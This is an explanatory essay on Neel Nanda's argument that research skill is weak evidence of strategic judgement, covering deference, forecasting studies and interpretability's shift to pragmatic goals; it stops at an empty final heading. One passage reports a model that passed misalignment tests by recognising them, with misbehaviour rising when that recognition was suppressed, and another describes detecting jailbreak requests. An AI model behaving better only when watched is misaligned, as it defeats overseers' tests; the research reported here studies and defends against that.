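# Neel Nanda's argument that good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes

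## What the post claims

*Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* is a short essay by Neel Nanda about whose opinions deserve trust in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm. Nanda argues that a strong record in technical research is only limited evidence of good judgement about the larger course of AI, and that people too readily rely on researchers for that judgement. He is a technical researcher himself, and leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what an AI model does by studying its internal workings. He has also mentored about fifty people through MATS, an AI safety training programme, according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*.

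Nanda posted the essay on 22 March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's public debate, as a link to his blog. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical work, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, meaning they highlighted it for readers, and the moderator who announced this welcomed Nanda's willingness to use himself as the example.

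Nanda often gives talks on interpretability, and listeners tend to ask questions beyond the subject of the talk. They ask for the field's theory of change, meaning how the work should lead to the outcome it aims at. They also ask whether it will really help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and whether any of it matters if some AI companies do not take alignment seriously. Nanda is happy to answer, but thinks people take the answers "way too seriously" because they assume that someone good at research must be well qualified to answer such questions.

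Nanda bases this on his own experience and offers no survey. One commenter suggested that audiences ask a speaker big questions because the speaker has standing, much as people ask film stars about geopolitics, without necessarily confusing research skill with strategic skill. That may well be true of some audiences, but it challenges Nanda's explanation more than his complaint, since a listener who believes an answer because of the speaker's standing still has no evidence that the answer is good.

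### Research takes, strategic takes and deference

Nanda illustrates his two terms with examples but never formally defines them. A research take is a judgement about a technical research question, such as which experiment to run or whether a method works. A strategic take is a judgement about the big picture of AI, such as which risks matter most, what companies and governments will do, or whether a research field will help. Nanda's examples of strategic questions include whether there will be a Manhattan Project for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He also asks how large an "alignment tax", or extra cost for safety, companies and governments will accept, and whether catastrophe is more likely to come from loss of control over AI systems, misuse or accidents.

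Deference means believing something mainly because someone else believes it, rather than because one has followed the reasons. Nanda objects to it only on big-picture questions. He says explicitly that it makes sense to defer to experienced researchers about what people in the field believe, and he less explicitly leaves room for deference on technical questions. He also allows that someone who thinks about strategy can make up for shallow technical knowledge by having experts available to catch mistakes. But he warns that people's opinions largely reflect those of the people they talk to most, so a researcher can reliably report what colleagues think without giving much assurance that they are right.

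### How strong the claim is

In the title, Nanda denies only that a good research record is enough to show good strategic judgement. He calls the record "weak evidence" of such judgement in the summary and "moderate evidence, but far from sufficient" in the body.

As an invented example, suppose that one person in ten in the field has good strategic judgement, and that a strong research record is twice as common among those people as among everyone else. Someone with such a record then has about an 18 per cent chance of having good strategic judgement, up from 10 per cent. If the record is five times as common among people with good judgement, the chance rises to about 36 per cent. One or two bad predictions would be enough to outweigh the record in the first case, and it would take more in the second. But in both cases the researcher is still more likely than not to lack good strategic judgement.

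The answer depends as much on the starting figure as on the strength of the evidence. If half the field had good strategic judgement, the same two records would give 67 and 83 per cent, and a listener could fairly treat a strong researcher as a probable authority on strategy. So the claim that good research takes are "not sufficient" depends on strategic skill being uncommon. Nanda thinks it is, mainly because people so seldom find out whether they were right about big-picture questions.

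Under either wording, someone who knows nothing else about two speakers should give more weight to the one with the research record, but should want further evidence before adopting that speaker's view of the future. Neither wording gives a reason to think that good researchers are worse than others at strategy, or that their strategic opinions are worthless.

### A hard case: choosing what to research

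Research questions and strategic questions are easy to tell apart at the extremes. Whether an experiment measured what it was meant to measure is a research question, and whether governments will take over AI development is a strategic one. Many of a research leader's decisions involve both. Choosing a research direction means judging whether a method can be made to work and whether success would matter by the time powerful AI arrives. Nanda's own change of mind about interpretability is a good test case because he and his colleagues have explained their reasons at length.

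In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Nanda said that he had entered the field four or five years earlier hoping to understand everything important inside a model. He was encouraged by having worked out the unexpectedly elegant algorithm that a small model had learned for modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), using only the model's parameters. He thought that the larger goal was quite likely out of reach, but that success would be valuable enough to justify trying. He had originally seen a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal", but by 2025 he saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". MATS dates the start of this change to mid-2024.

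The two positions can have the same expected benefit, since a small chance of an enormous gain can be worth as much as a large chance of a moderate one. Nanda stressed that he did not want the field to shrink, but he had changed his mind about what sort of work made sense. He had given up hope that researchers could one day explain so much of a model that the rest was too small to hide any deception. He did not expect any other method to guarantee that a model was free of deception either.

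Part of the reason was experimental. Four days after the essay, Nanda and his team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), which tested the sparse autoencoder, a tool that they and much of the field had worked on extensively. It is a second network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary, in the hope that each component stands for one concept. The team tested whether these components helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including requests that used jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into complying) absent from the detector's training data. They expected a detector with only a handful of components to handle unfamiliar wordings better, because it would be less able to fit accidents of the training data.

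The autoencoder detectors did not match the rival method, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that uses all the model's internal numbers at once. The probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector with a single autoencoder component could not fit the training examples. One with about twenty components could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

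Smith and colleagues then went beyond reporting measurements, and were careful to say so. They described the probing results as disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own", and cited other negative results on steering models and on making models forget things. They also drew on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a study Nanda co-wrote that matched several apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they win. They speculated that the field had over-invested, but admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. A researcher's skill is good evidence on whether sparse autoencoders lost to the probe. Whether a field should move its people elsewhere also depends on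 what later versions of the tool will do and what else those people could work on, and the experiment covers only some of that.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its goal and would work directly on problems that must be solved for AGI to go well. They pointed to their work on sparse autoencoders, where months of improving the standard scores had taught them little about whether the tool was useful. They learned much more once they tried it on practical tasks.

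They also pointed to work at Anthropic, another AI company. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in the company's tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers there used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8 per cent. They did this without anything like a full understanding of the network.

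The decision also rested on guesses about the future. The team wanted their work to pay off within about ten years, and they put enough probability on AGI arriving in two to five years to favour work that would be useful in that window. If AGI did come soon, they expected the first dangerous systems to look similar to current language models. Experiments on 2025 models could not test either belief. The team did argue that quick feedback would make research faster even if AGI were twenty years away, so their case does not depend entirely on their timelines. But they also recommended that the typical additional researcher become more pragmatic. That recommendation depends on what other researchers are doing, and the team conceded that they found it hard to tell whether the ambitious approach was overcrowded.

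In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a procedure that involves both research and strategic judgement. His team picks a distant goal, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from recognising tests. It then picks a "proxy task", a related task that it can measure on today's models. Experiments can show whether a method succeeds at the proxy task, but whether the proxy resembles the future problem closely enough to be worth solving is a strategic take. Nanda acknowledged that some of the goals cannot be tested yet.

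Capable researchers reached different conclusions from much the same record. Within days, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended full understanding as the goal and cited steady progress in finding simple circuits that faithfully describe what networks compute. Members of Nanda's own team disagreed about how much room to leave for curiosity-driven research.

Later papers have challenged the technical side of Nanda's pessimism. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an old image model had made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them did. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons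 as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

This makes the failure of sparse autoencoders weaker evidence that networks are hopelessly messy. It doesn't vindicate the tool, which people built to untangle networks that may have needed much less untangling. It affects Nanda's doubt about guarantees less, because ruling out deception would require an account of everything in a network that matters, and readable neurons provide only part of that.

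The readability of neurons also doesn't decide what a team should work on. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had long been to understand networks fully, had shifted over the past year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team had made a similar change a year earlier, partly out of disappointment with the attempt to understand networks fully. Lindsey's reasons had more to do with need, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and their misbehaviour towards real people and systems has to be investigated now.

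## Why research skill is limited evidence of strategic judgement

Nanda's main reason for not inferring strategic skill from research skill is that researchers find out they are wrong far more often than strategists do. To test whether a particular part of a model handles addition, a researcher can switch that part off and see whether the model still adds. A prediction that governments will force AI companies to slow down may take ten years to check, and in the meantime strategists have to extrapolate from past trends and reason by analogy. Nanda suspects that some researchers do very well where feedback is plentiful and much worse where it is scarce, because they can form a bad strategic view and never get the evidence that would make them drop it.

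Feedback on the largest questions is scarce. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the risk of human extinction or comparable disaster as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Forecasters learn late, if ever, whether they were right, and they have no dependable early signs to go by.

Shorter-range questions about AI are easier to learn from. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with what happened. The median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. But a benchmark score is only one part of a strategic take, and people who agree on the score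 can still disagree completely about what companies or governments will do next.

### When experience produces skill

Gary Klein spent much of his career documenting the successes of experts' intuition, and Daniel Kahneman spent much of his documenting its failures. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation contains cues that predict what will happen and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander usually meets both conditions, because buildings tend to show signs before they collapse and the commander has seen many fires. A stock trader does not meet the first, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

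Kahneman and Klein drew on a 1992 review in which James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experienced members performed well. Physicists, mathematicians, astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges did, while stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did not. Shanteau did not classify AI strategists, but intelligence analysts are probably the closest match, since they also have to work out what secretive organisations will do from partial evidence. He also found that experts do better when what they judge stays the same, whereas AI keeps changing.

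Kahneman's early career suggests that Nanda may be too hopeful about feedback. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent a story is, whatever the quality of the evidence behind it. A coherent account of how AI will develop can therefore seem like knowledge both to the person who holds it and to an audience.

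Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, though, meaning judgements that come to mind at once and without deliberate reasoning. Their conditions apply more directly to an answer that a speaker gives on the spot after a talk, which is the situation Nanda complains about, than to a strategic take based on months of written argument that other people can check step by step.

One commenter who works in AI policy agreed with Nanda in general but thought that much depends on the field. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers get such good feedback that they have little practice at reasoning without it. Social scientists get more of that practice, the commenter said, naming Francis Fukuyama and James C. Scott as political thinkers with clear strategic skill. Nanda accepted that thinking about society, politics and power is more relevant to strategy, though he thought interpretability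 also trains some of the necessary abilities. His main worry was that where feedback is poor, nobody can easily tell who is right, and he asked how the commenter knew that these thinkers were good. The commenter conceded that it is sometimes extremely difficult to tell until events have settled the matter, and gave Fukuyama's prediction of the "end of history" as one example.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already tested experts from fields of this kind. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what "expert" could then mean. (Nanda similarly argues that the people who seem competent about AI disagree too much to be all that correct.) Tetlock then collected experts' long-range forecasts of political and economic events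 and compared them with what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein, it was clear after fifteen years that these experienced and highly educated people had done no better on long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task itself, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. They ask what the twentieth century would have looked like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

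Tetlock's result is evidence against the idea that years in a slow-feedback field produce foresight. It also supports a stronger conclusion than Nanda's. If nobody can forecast large political developments over the long run, an audience would gain nothing on those questions by replacing the interpretability researcher with a professor of politics. But many strategic questions about AI, such as whether a safety method will still work on the next few generations of models, are nearer or more technical than the ones Kahneman and Klein have in mind. Comparing experts with newspaper readers also can't show whether the best researchers have better strategic judgement than mediocre ones.

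### What a research record is worth

Nanda also thinks that strategy needs a rare ability to think clearly about confusing questions, and that empirical research uses this ability only a little. He describes many of his own projects as "plucking the low hanging fruit". He makes a partial exception for ground-breaking work, such as Chris Olah's original research on circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job inside a network. Such work is better evidence of clear thinking, especially if someone does it more than once, since a single success could be luck. But Nanda takes it as evidence that a person can pursue an ambitious research goal, not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter when AGI arrives.

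Research skill is some evidence of strategic judgement, but much weaker evidence than it feels. The two skills are different but can still go together, since someone who is quick, careful and honest about mistakes will probably be better than average at both. One commenter was embarrassed to have reasoned roughly like this at a session Nanda held: he had come top of his class in mathematics at Cambridge, so he must be one of the smartest people in the world, and smart people are right about lots of things.

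Counting people in the earlier example shows why research skill is limited evidence of strategic judgement. In an invented field of 1,000 people with 100 good strategists, 40 of those 100 might be strong researchers, along with 180 of the other 900. Only 40 of the 220 strong researchers, or 18 per cent, would then be good strategists.

Now suppose the two skills are much more closely linked, so that 80 per cent of good strategists are strong researchers. The chance that a strong researcher is a good strategist rises only to 80 in 260, or 31 per cent.

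In the first case, an audience that listens only to strong researchers will miss 60 of the 100 good strategists. In the second, it will miss only 20, and those 20 are scattered among 740 people. A research record would then be a sensible way to narrow the search, but still a poor reason to trust any particular strong researcher's strategic judgement. Nanda offers no data on which case is closer to the real field.

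By the same arithmetic, ground-breaking work is stronger evidence if it really is much rarer among people with poor strategic judgement. If it were ten times as common among good strategists as among others, the chance that someone who had produced it was a good strategist would be about 53 per cent. A second breakthrough would make luck a less likely explanation of the first, but if the same research talent produced both, the second would add little evidence of good strategic judgement.

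### Knowledge and inside information

Strategy also takes knowledge that employers don't look for when they hire researchers, and Nanda says he wasn't selected for it either. Besides the examples already given, his list includes the capabilities and "psychology" of future AI systems, and the economics that will determine which companies reach AGI first. It also includes whether "first" is the right way to think about it, since several companies might get there in stages with no decisive moment. His possible sources of catastrophe include structural risks, which arise from how companies and states interact rather than from one actor's mistake or malice, and the possibility of something everyone has missed.

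Some of these subjects are closer to a researcher's work than others. People who study models every day learn a good deal about what models can do, and Nanda grants that time spent thinking about AGI safety helps strategic judgement and tends to come with research experience. He would find it harder to argue that research experience brings knowledge of national politics.

One commenter objected that prominence itself generally improves a researcher's strategic views, because well-known researchers get more confidential information and more time with important people, whether or not their strategic views are good. The commenter added that people also try harder to persuade prominent researchers, but thought the overall effect was probably positive.

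In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders (2026), writing for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, roughly estimate part of this advantage. Buck compares a job at a leading AI company, with the private information an employee would normally get, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know some number of months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful for helping AI go well if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

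Buck arrived at that number by considering three kinds of information, without using a formula. He thought the most important was how companies do safety work and how their people are likely to behave under pressure, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do, and then technical advances in how companies design and train them. He also asked some AI company staff, whose median view was similar, but said he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

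He had several reasons for keeping the figure low. Employees learn their own company's secrets but mostly have to wait to learn those of its competitors. Companies were also releasing models fairly soon after finishing them, whereas OpenAI had finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Buck expected the gap to widen again if a leading company's AI began to speed up its own research, because that company would be under less pressure to release its models.

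Foresight of 2.5 months is much more useful for predicting the next model than for judging whether governments will accept expensive safety measures in ten years' time. But the estimate probably understates the benefit of prominence. Buck already hears the industry's rumours and talks to company researchers constantly, so he was estimating how much a job would add to that access. Most people, including students at Nanda's talks, have much less access to begin with.

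The commenter's objection therefore has some merit, particularly on what companies are likely to adopt. That topic is on Nanda's list and is close to the kind of information Buck valued most. But people who have this information may still reason poorly from it. Some company staff told Buck that inside knowledge had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, while others said it had not changed their views much.

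### Whether strategy is one skill

All of this treats strategic judgement as a single ability, which it may not be. One commenter argued that even skilled strategists are useless on a panel unless they have thought deeply about the particular question or one close to it, and that their views can go out of date quickly. Nanda disagreed. He thought that someone who has thought a lot about AI in general can say something fairly useful on the spot, just as he can about parts of interpretability he has spent little time on. The commenter accepted that some skill carries over, but still expected experts in one area to be "significantly behind experts on the others". The areas they listed were technical alignment, company and government strategy, AI capabilities and the welfare of AI systems.

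The psychological evidence mostly supports the commenter. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their job but not others, and they think this is the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Nanda's comparison with interpretability also favours him a little, because a new topic within interpretability still comes with familiar methods and quick feedback.

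If skill divides this finely within one profession, it is even less likely to carry over from running experiments to predicting governments, and in that respect fractionation strengthens Nanda's case. But it also makes "good strategist" too broad a label. The same researcher could be one of the best people to ask whether a safety method will still work in stronger models, and no better than average at judging an arms control treaty. The invented 10 per cent in the example and the strength of the link with research skill would then both vary with the kind of question.

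### How experts' forecasts turned out

A forecasting tournament gives some idea of where expertise in AI does help. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored their answers to the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

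Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so by less, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7 per cent. The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

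That supports asking AI experts about AI capabilities, the subject on Nanda's list nearest to their work, but the evidence is weaker because experts were further off than superforecasters on the climate questions. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Perhaps experts expect technology to advance faster than superforecasters do, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

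Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. By contrast, Tetlock's newspaper readers did about as well as the experts, and the tournament's shorter time span may partly explain the difference. Still, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing one group over the other would have.

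The tournament bears on how far success at questions with quick answers carries over to the largest questions, but it can't test Nanda's claim directly because it did not compare strong researchers with weak ones. The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about catastrophe by 2100. The accurate forecasters may still have better judgement about long-term risk than others, since nobody knows the outcomes yet. But they disagreed about the risk, so a listener who decided to trust the most accurate of them would still have to choose between their answers.

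## How far to defer on strategic questions

Strategic takes usually can't be checked in time to act on them, so a listener has to decide how much weight to give them. Nanda had already written about this in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), when he worked at Anthropic and was fairly new to the field. People had told him that he needed an inside view, and he found this so stressful that he almost gave up on AI safety. He thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether the problem was real and which research would help, even though clever people who had spent years on those questions still disagreed.

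Nanda uses "inside view" to mean a belief based on one's own model and arguments, without deferring to others. Forecasters use the phrase differently, for an intuitive judgement as opposed to one based on how often similar things have happened. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to what other people think. Someone whose own reasoning puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 per cent might settle on 30 per cent after learning that well-informed people think it much lower.

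### Why form a view at all

Nanda gave four reasons to form an inside view. It may be more accurate than a borrowed belief, it helps people stay motivated, it guides the many small decisions that good research requires, and it helps the community because independent thinkers notice mistakes others have missed. He doubted the first reason, since he could easily find several people who were smarter than him and had thought about a problem for longer, and average their views. Motivation mattered most to him. He ranked research quality equal to "impact", apparently his name here for accuracy, and put the benefit to the community far below, worth at most 5 per cent of his effort.

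To show how a view helps research, Nanda imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who can't tell who is right should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right. But Nanda thinks the newcomer will get much more done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and working on their agenda. If the alternative is to divide the time equally, a tenth of the effort goes to the correct agenda on average either way. Picking one is therefore better only if a year on one agenda produces more than ten times what five weeks would.

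Becoming more committed to an agenda doesn't raise the newcomer's 10 per cent chance of having picked the right one. A researcher who adopted an agenda in order to work well on it will naturally present its theory of change as though it were correct when giving a talk. Listeners may mistake this working assumption for a considered forecast unless they ask what the researcher believes after weighing the other nine agendas.

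Nanda's advice was to "defer intelligently" by asking why a person's opinions should be more accurate than one's own, and on which subjects. He was more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. He would believe a Cambridge professor about a mathematical fact but not about how best to teach undergraduates, because the professor hasn't tried enough methods to know.

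The 2025 essay applies both tests to AI researchers, who get plenty of feedback on experiments but little on strategy. Its advice is close to what Nanda was doing in 2022, when he tried hard to form his own views but made big decisions largely by deferring. He now recommends learning many people's views well enough to argue them coherently, then combining them into an overall view. He thinks forming your own views can also be valuable, but calls it "somewhat overrated". He has become less confident about whom to trust. In 2022 he thought it was easy to find people with better judgement than his, but in 2025 he warned that impressive papers are not enough to identify them.

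### The case for modesty

Nanda's 2022 post recommends a much stronger defence of deference, Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). It argues that a person's own convictions should count for no more than those of one other equally well-placed person. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam is still 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60 per cent, and would have a lower error over thousands of such trees than someone who favoured either of them.

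Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 60 per cent too. He already used the look of the leaves to reach his 80 per cent, so if he goes back above 60 because they still look like oak leaves to him, he counts that evidence twice.

Lewis would move further towards other people's views when they are clearly better informed. His rough rule is to find the group most likely to know the answer, then believe what its members agree on. If they disagree, one should have little confidence in any answer.

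A listener can't easily use Nanda's question about feedback to justify ignoring this rule. Lewis points out that people often find a flaw in the experts and then trust themselves, without asking whether they have the same flaw. A student who learns that interpretability researchers rarely find out whether their strategic takes were right has a reason to trust those researchers less, but the student doesn't get that feedback on their own takes either.

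The rule is harder to apply when it isn't clear who the experts are. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives would soon become many orders of magnitude more powerful. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. An interpretability researcher asked about governments and AGI may be like the explosives expert, who knows a closely related subject deeply but not the one that will decide the answer. Lewis concedes that working out which group to follow takes some of the independent judgement that modesty was supposed to replace.

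### When everyone defers

Averaging also goes wrong if people have already adjusted their opinions to one another's before announcing them. In another of Lewis's examples, Charlie joins Adam and Beatrice and would say 40 per cent on his own evidence. The three independent opinions average 53 per cent. But Beatrice has already moved to 60 out of respect for Adam, who hasn't moved. Charlie hears 80 and 60, averages them with his own 40, and also says 60. The three announced figures then average 67 per cent, with Adam's opinion given two thirds of the weight.

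This is the start of an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because each person counts earlier believers as independent evidence, although those believers were copying one another. In a similar example from Nanda, he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob has doubts about Alice but is impressed that two people agree, and Charlie then sees three people who agree.

A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where each person announced a mixture of their own estimate and the average so far. The more people relied on the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. This rule gives early guesses too much influence. If everyone announces an equal mix of their own estimate and the average so far, the first guess makes up about 11 per cent of the average of 100 people, instead of its fair share of 1 per cent.

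Lewis and Nanda both respond by separating the belief they would hold on their own from the one they hold all things considered. Lewis thinks it is usually more helpful to state the first publicly, because other people can then average it properly.

*Dangers of deference* (2022), by a LessWrong writer known as Tsvi, describes problems that this bookkeeping wouldn't remove. People who borrow a belief don't get the detail that produced it, so they can't use it well to guide action or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. People who defer to the same sources also make the same mistakes and leave the same possibilities unexplored. This gets worse when they choose whom to trust based on how many others already do.

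Even Lewis, who wants more modesty overall, complained that people on LessWrong and in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) were too quick to dismiss outside experts and too ready to agree with a few "thought leaders" of their own.

### Deferring gracefully

Tsvi returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), which accepts that nobody can become expert on most of the questions they care about. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AGI could wipe out humanity. Tsvi calls him the best strategic thinker on that risk, though others dispute this. But Tsvi also thinks that deference to Yudkowsky helped lead the field to put too much into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI.

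Tsvi's own career is one of the examples. When people asked in 2016 why Tsvi worked on decision theory, Tsvi gave a long explanation of how it might help control an AI's values. Tsvi now wishes the answer had been "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", with an interest in the subject and a knowledge of mathematics as further reasons.

If Tsvi is right, following better strategists isn't enough. In Tsvi's opinion, these people had found the best strategist available, and the field still made a large mistake because so many of them followed the same person.

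The diagnosis is one participant's impression, though, and Tsvi offers it tentatively. Wei Dai, who had argued against parts of Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have become experts on these questions first. Tsvi replied that even one of the questions would take at least a career, and someone just starting out certainly couldn't master them.

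Tsvi proposes that people say when they are deferring. If ten people say they expect AGI soon mainly because Alice does, a critic can examine Alice's argument instead of arguing with what looks like a consensus. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) suggests that people say where they got an idea and, if they adjust a probability to match other people's, also share the original figure.

Someone challenged on a belief they took from another person can refer the challenger to that person and say what would make them stop trusting that person, such as visible errors or fake credentials. Tsvi would give the trusted person "stewardship, not authority", meaning that people can withdraw their trust at any time and remain responsible for what they believe.

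These habits help people count independent opinions accurately, but they don't add any. If ten people openly follow Yudkowsky into decision theory, everyone can see that the case for it depends on one person's judgement, but all ten are still working on it. This would be less of a problem if newcomers chose at random, like the one Nanda imagines, because they would spread across the ten agendas. Real newcomers are more likely to follow whoever is most respected.

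People may also be worse off if they don't defer. Someone Tsvi had mentored and advised not to defer replied that social pressure and grantmaking both push people towards deference. This person wrote that anyone who openly disagrees has to be ready to lay out the entire argument from scratch, a standard that most people don't have to meet.

Two LessWrong posts from 2026 put more weight on independent thought than Nanda does. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (March 2026) points out that there is no neutral way to defer. For example, following superforecasters rather than the heads of AI companies means favouring a record of accuracy over inside information. So even a person who only wants to believe the experts has to judge what makes someone an expert on AGI.

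*11 ways to be less deferential* (May 2026) encourages people to accept their ignorance and have views anyway. The post recommends starting with basic questions, such as whether the world should be stopping AI, because people can discuss them reasonably well without much technical detail and too few do. It also suggests that people become less independent as they learn more. That may be true, but people who haven't read much are also more likely to repeat old mistakes. Lewis despaired of amateurs who announced solutions to famous problems but turned out not to understand the basics well.

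### Whether averaging works

Nanda's advice to aggregate opinions is in tension with his own warning that people's opinions largely reflect those of the people they talk to. Lewis argues that individual errors partly cancel, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a typical guess. But that figure assumes the errors are independent. If half the variance in people's errors comes from something they all share, such as having learned the subject from the same few writers, averaging doesn't reduce that half. Ten such people are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two.

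Averaging forecasts clearly helped in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but its participants came from several fields. A student who asks everyone at one AI safety conference may hear the same opinion many times.

Nanda asks people to do more than average others' views, which gives some protection against double-counting. Someone who can argue each view properly will notice if five people expect AGI soon for the same reason, and can count that as one argument. In 2022 he suggested asking researchers where they most disagree with others, then summarising their answers back to them and asking what was wrong or missing.

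This works less well against assumptions so common that nobody states them. To find those, a listener needs people who learned about AI somewhere else or worked out their own views. Nanda may be right that forming a view makes an individual only a little more accurate, but other people benefit from having another independent opinion to aggregate. His limit of 5 per cent of a person's effort might even be enough to produce such opinions, if most people used it.

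### Why people over-defer

All this advice is for people who defer because they want to be right. But the commenter who compared speakers with film stars thought that audiences often want other things. In this view, they recognise Nanda as a member of an elite and hope for inside knowledge, contact with important people and the latest thinking from those "in the room". *11 ways to be less deferential* likewise suggests that people defer intellectually to those with status.

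But the same commenter had been impressed by Nanda's Cambridge results, which is close to the mistake Nanda describes, so people probably defer for both reasons. Nanda recommends asking what evidence there is that a speaker is good at strategy. This will help less where status is the cause, because someone who agrees with a prominent researcher to get a grant has a reason to agree whether or not the researcher is good at strategy.

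Another commenter thought that a speaker could do little to prevent deference, and that some junior researchers would still defer to Nanda even if he repeated the whole essay after every talk. The commenter compared this to Monty Python's film *Life of Brian*, in which a crowd takes Brian's denial that he is the Messiah as further evidence that he is. Some people, the commenter wrote, will take Nanda's request not to trust his strategic judgement blindly as a sign that he is humble and grounded, and so trust him more.

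Nanda agreed and called this "very annoying for general epistemics", though he admitted that people's respect for his opinion was useful to him. He said he mainly wanted people to defer more intelligently in general, and had used himself as the example to avoid calling anyone else out.

The listeners in this story are being partly reasonable, since a speaker who admits to not knowing something is probably more honest than one who bluffs. But the speaker still doesn't know it. A more specific disclaimer would be harder to misread. For instance, Nanda could say which part of an answer comes from his team's experiments and which part is only what his colleagues believe.

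### Less confidence in everyone

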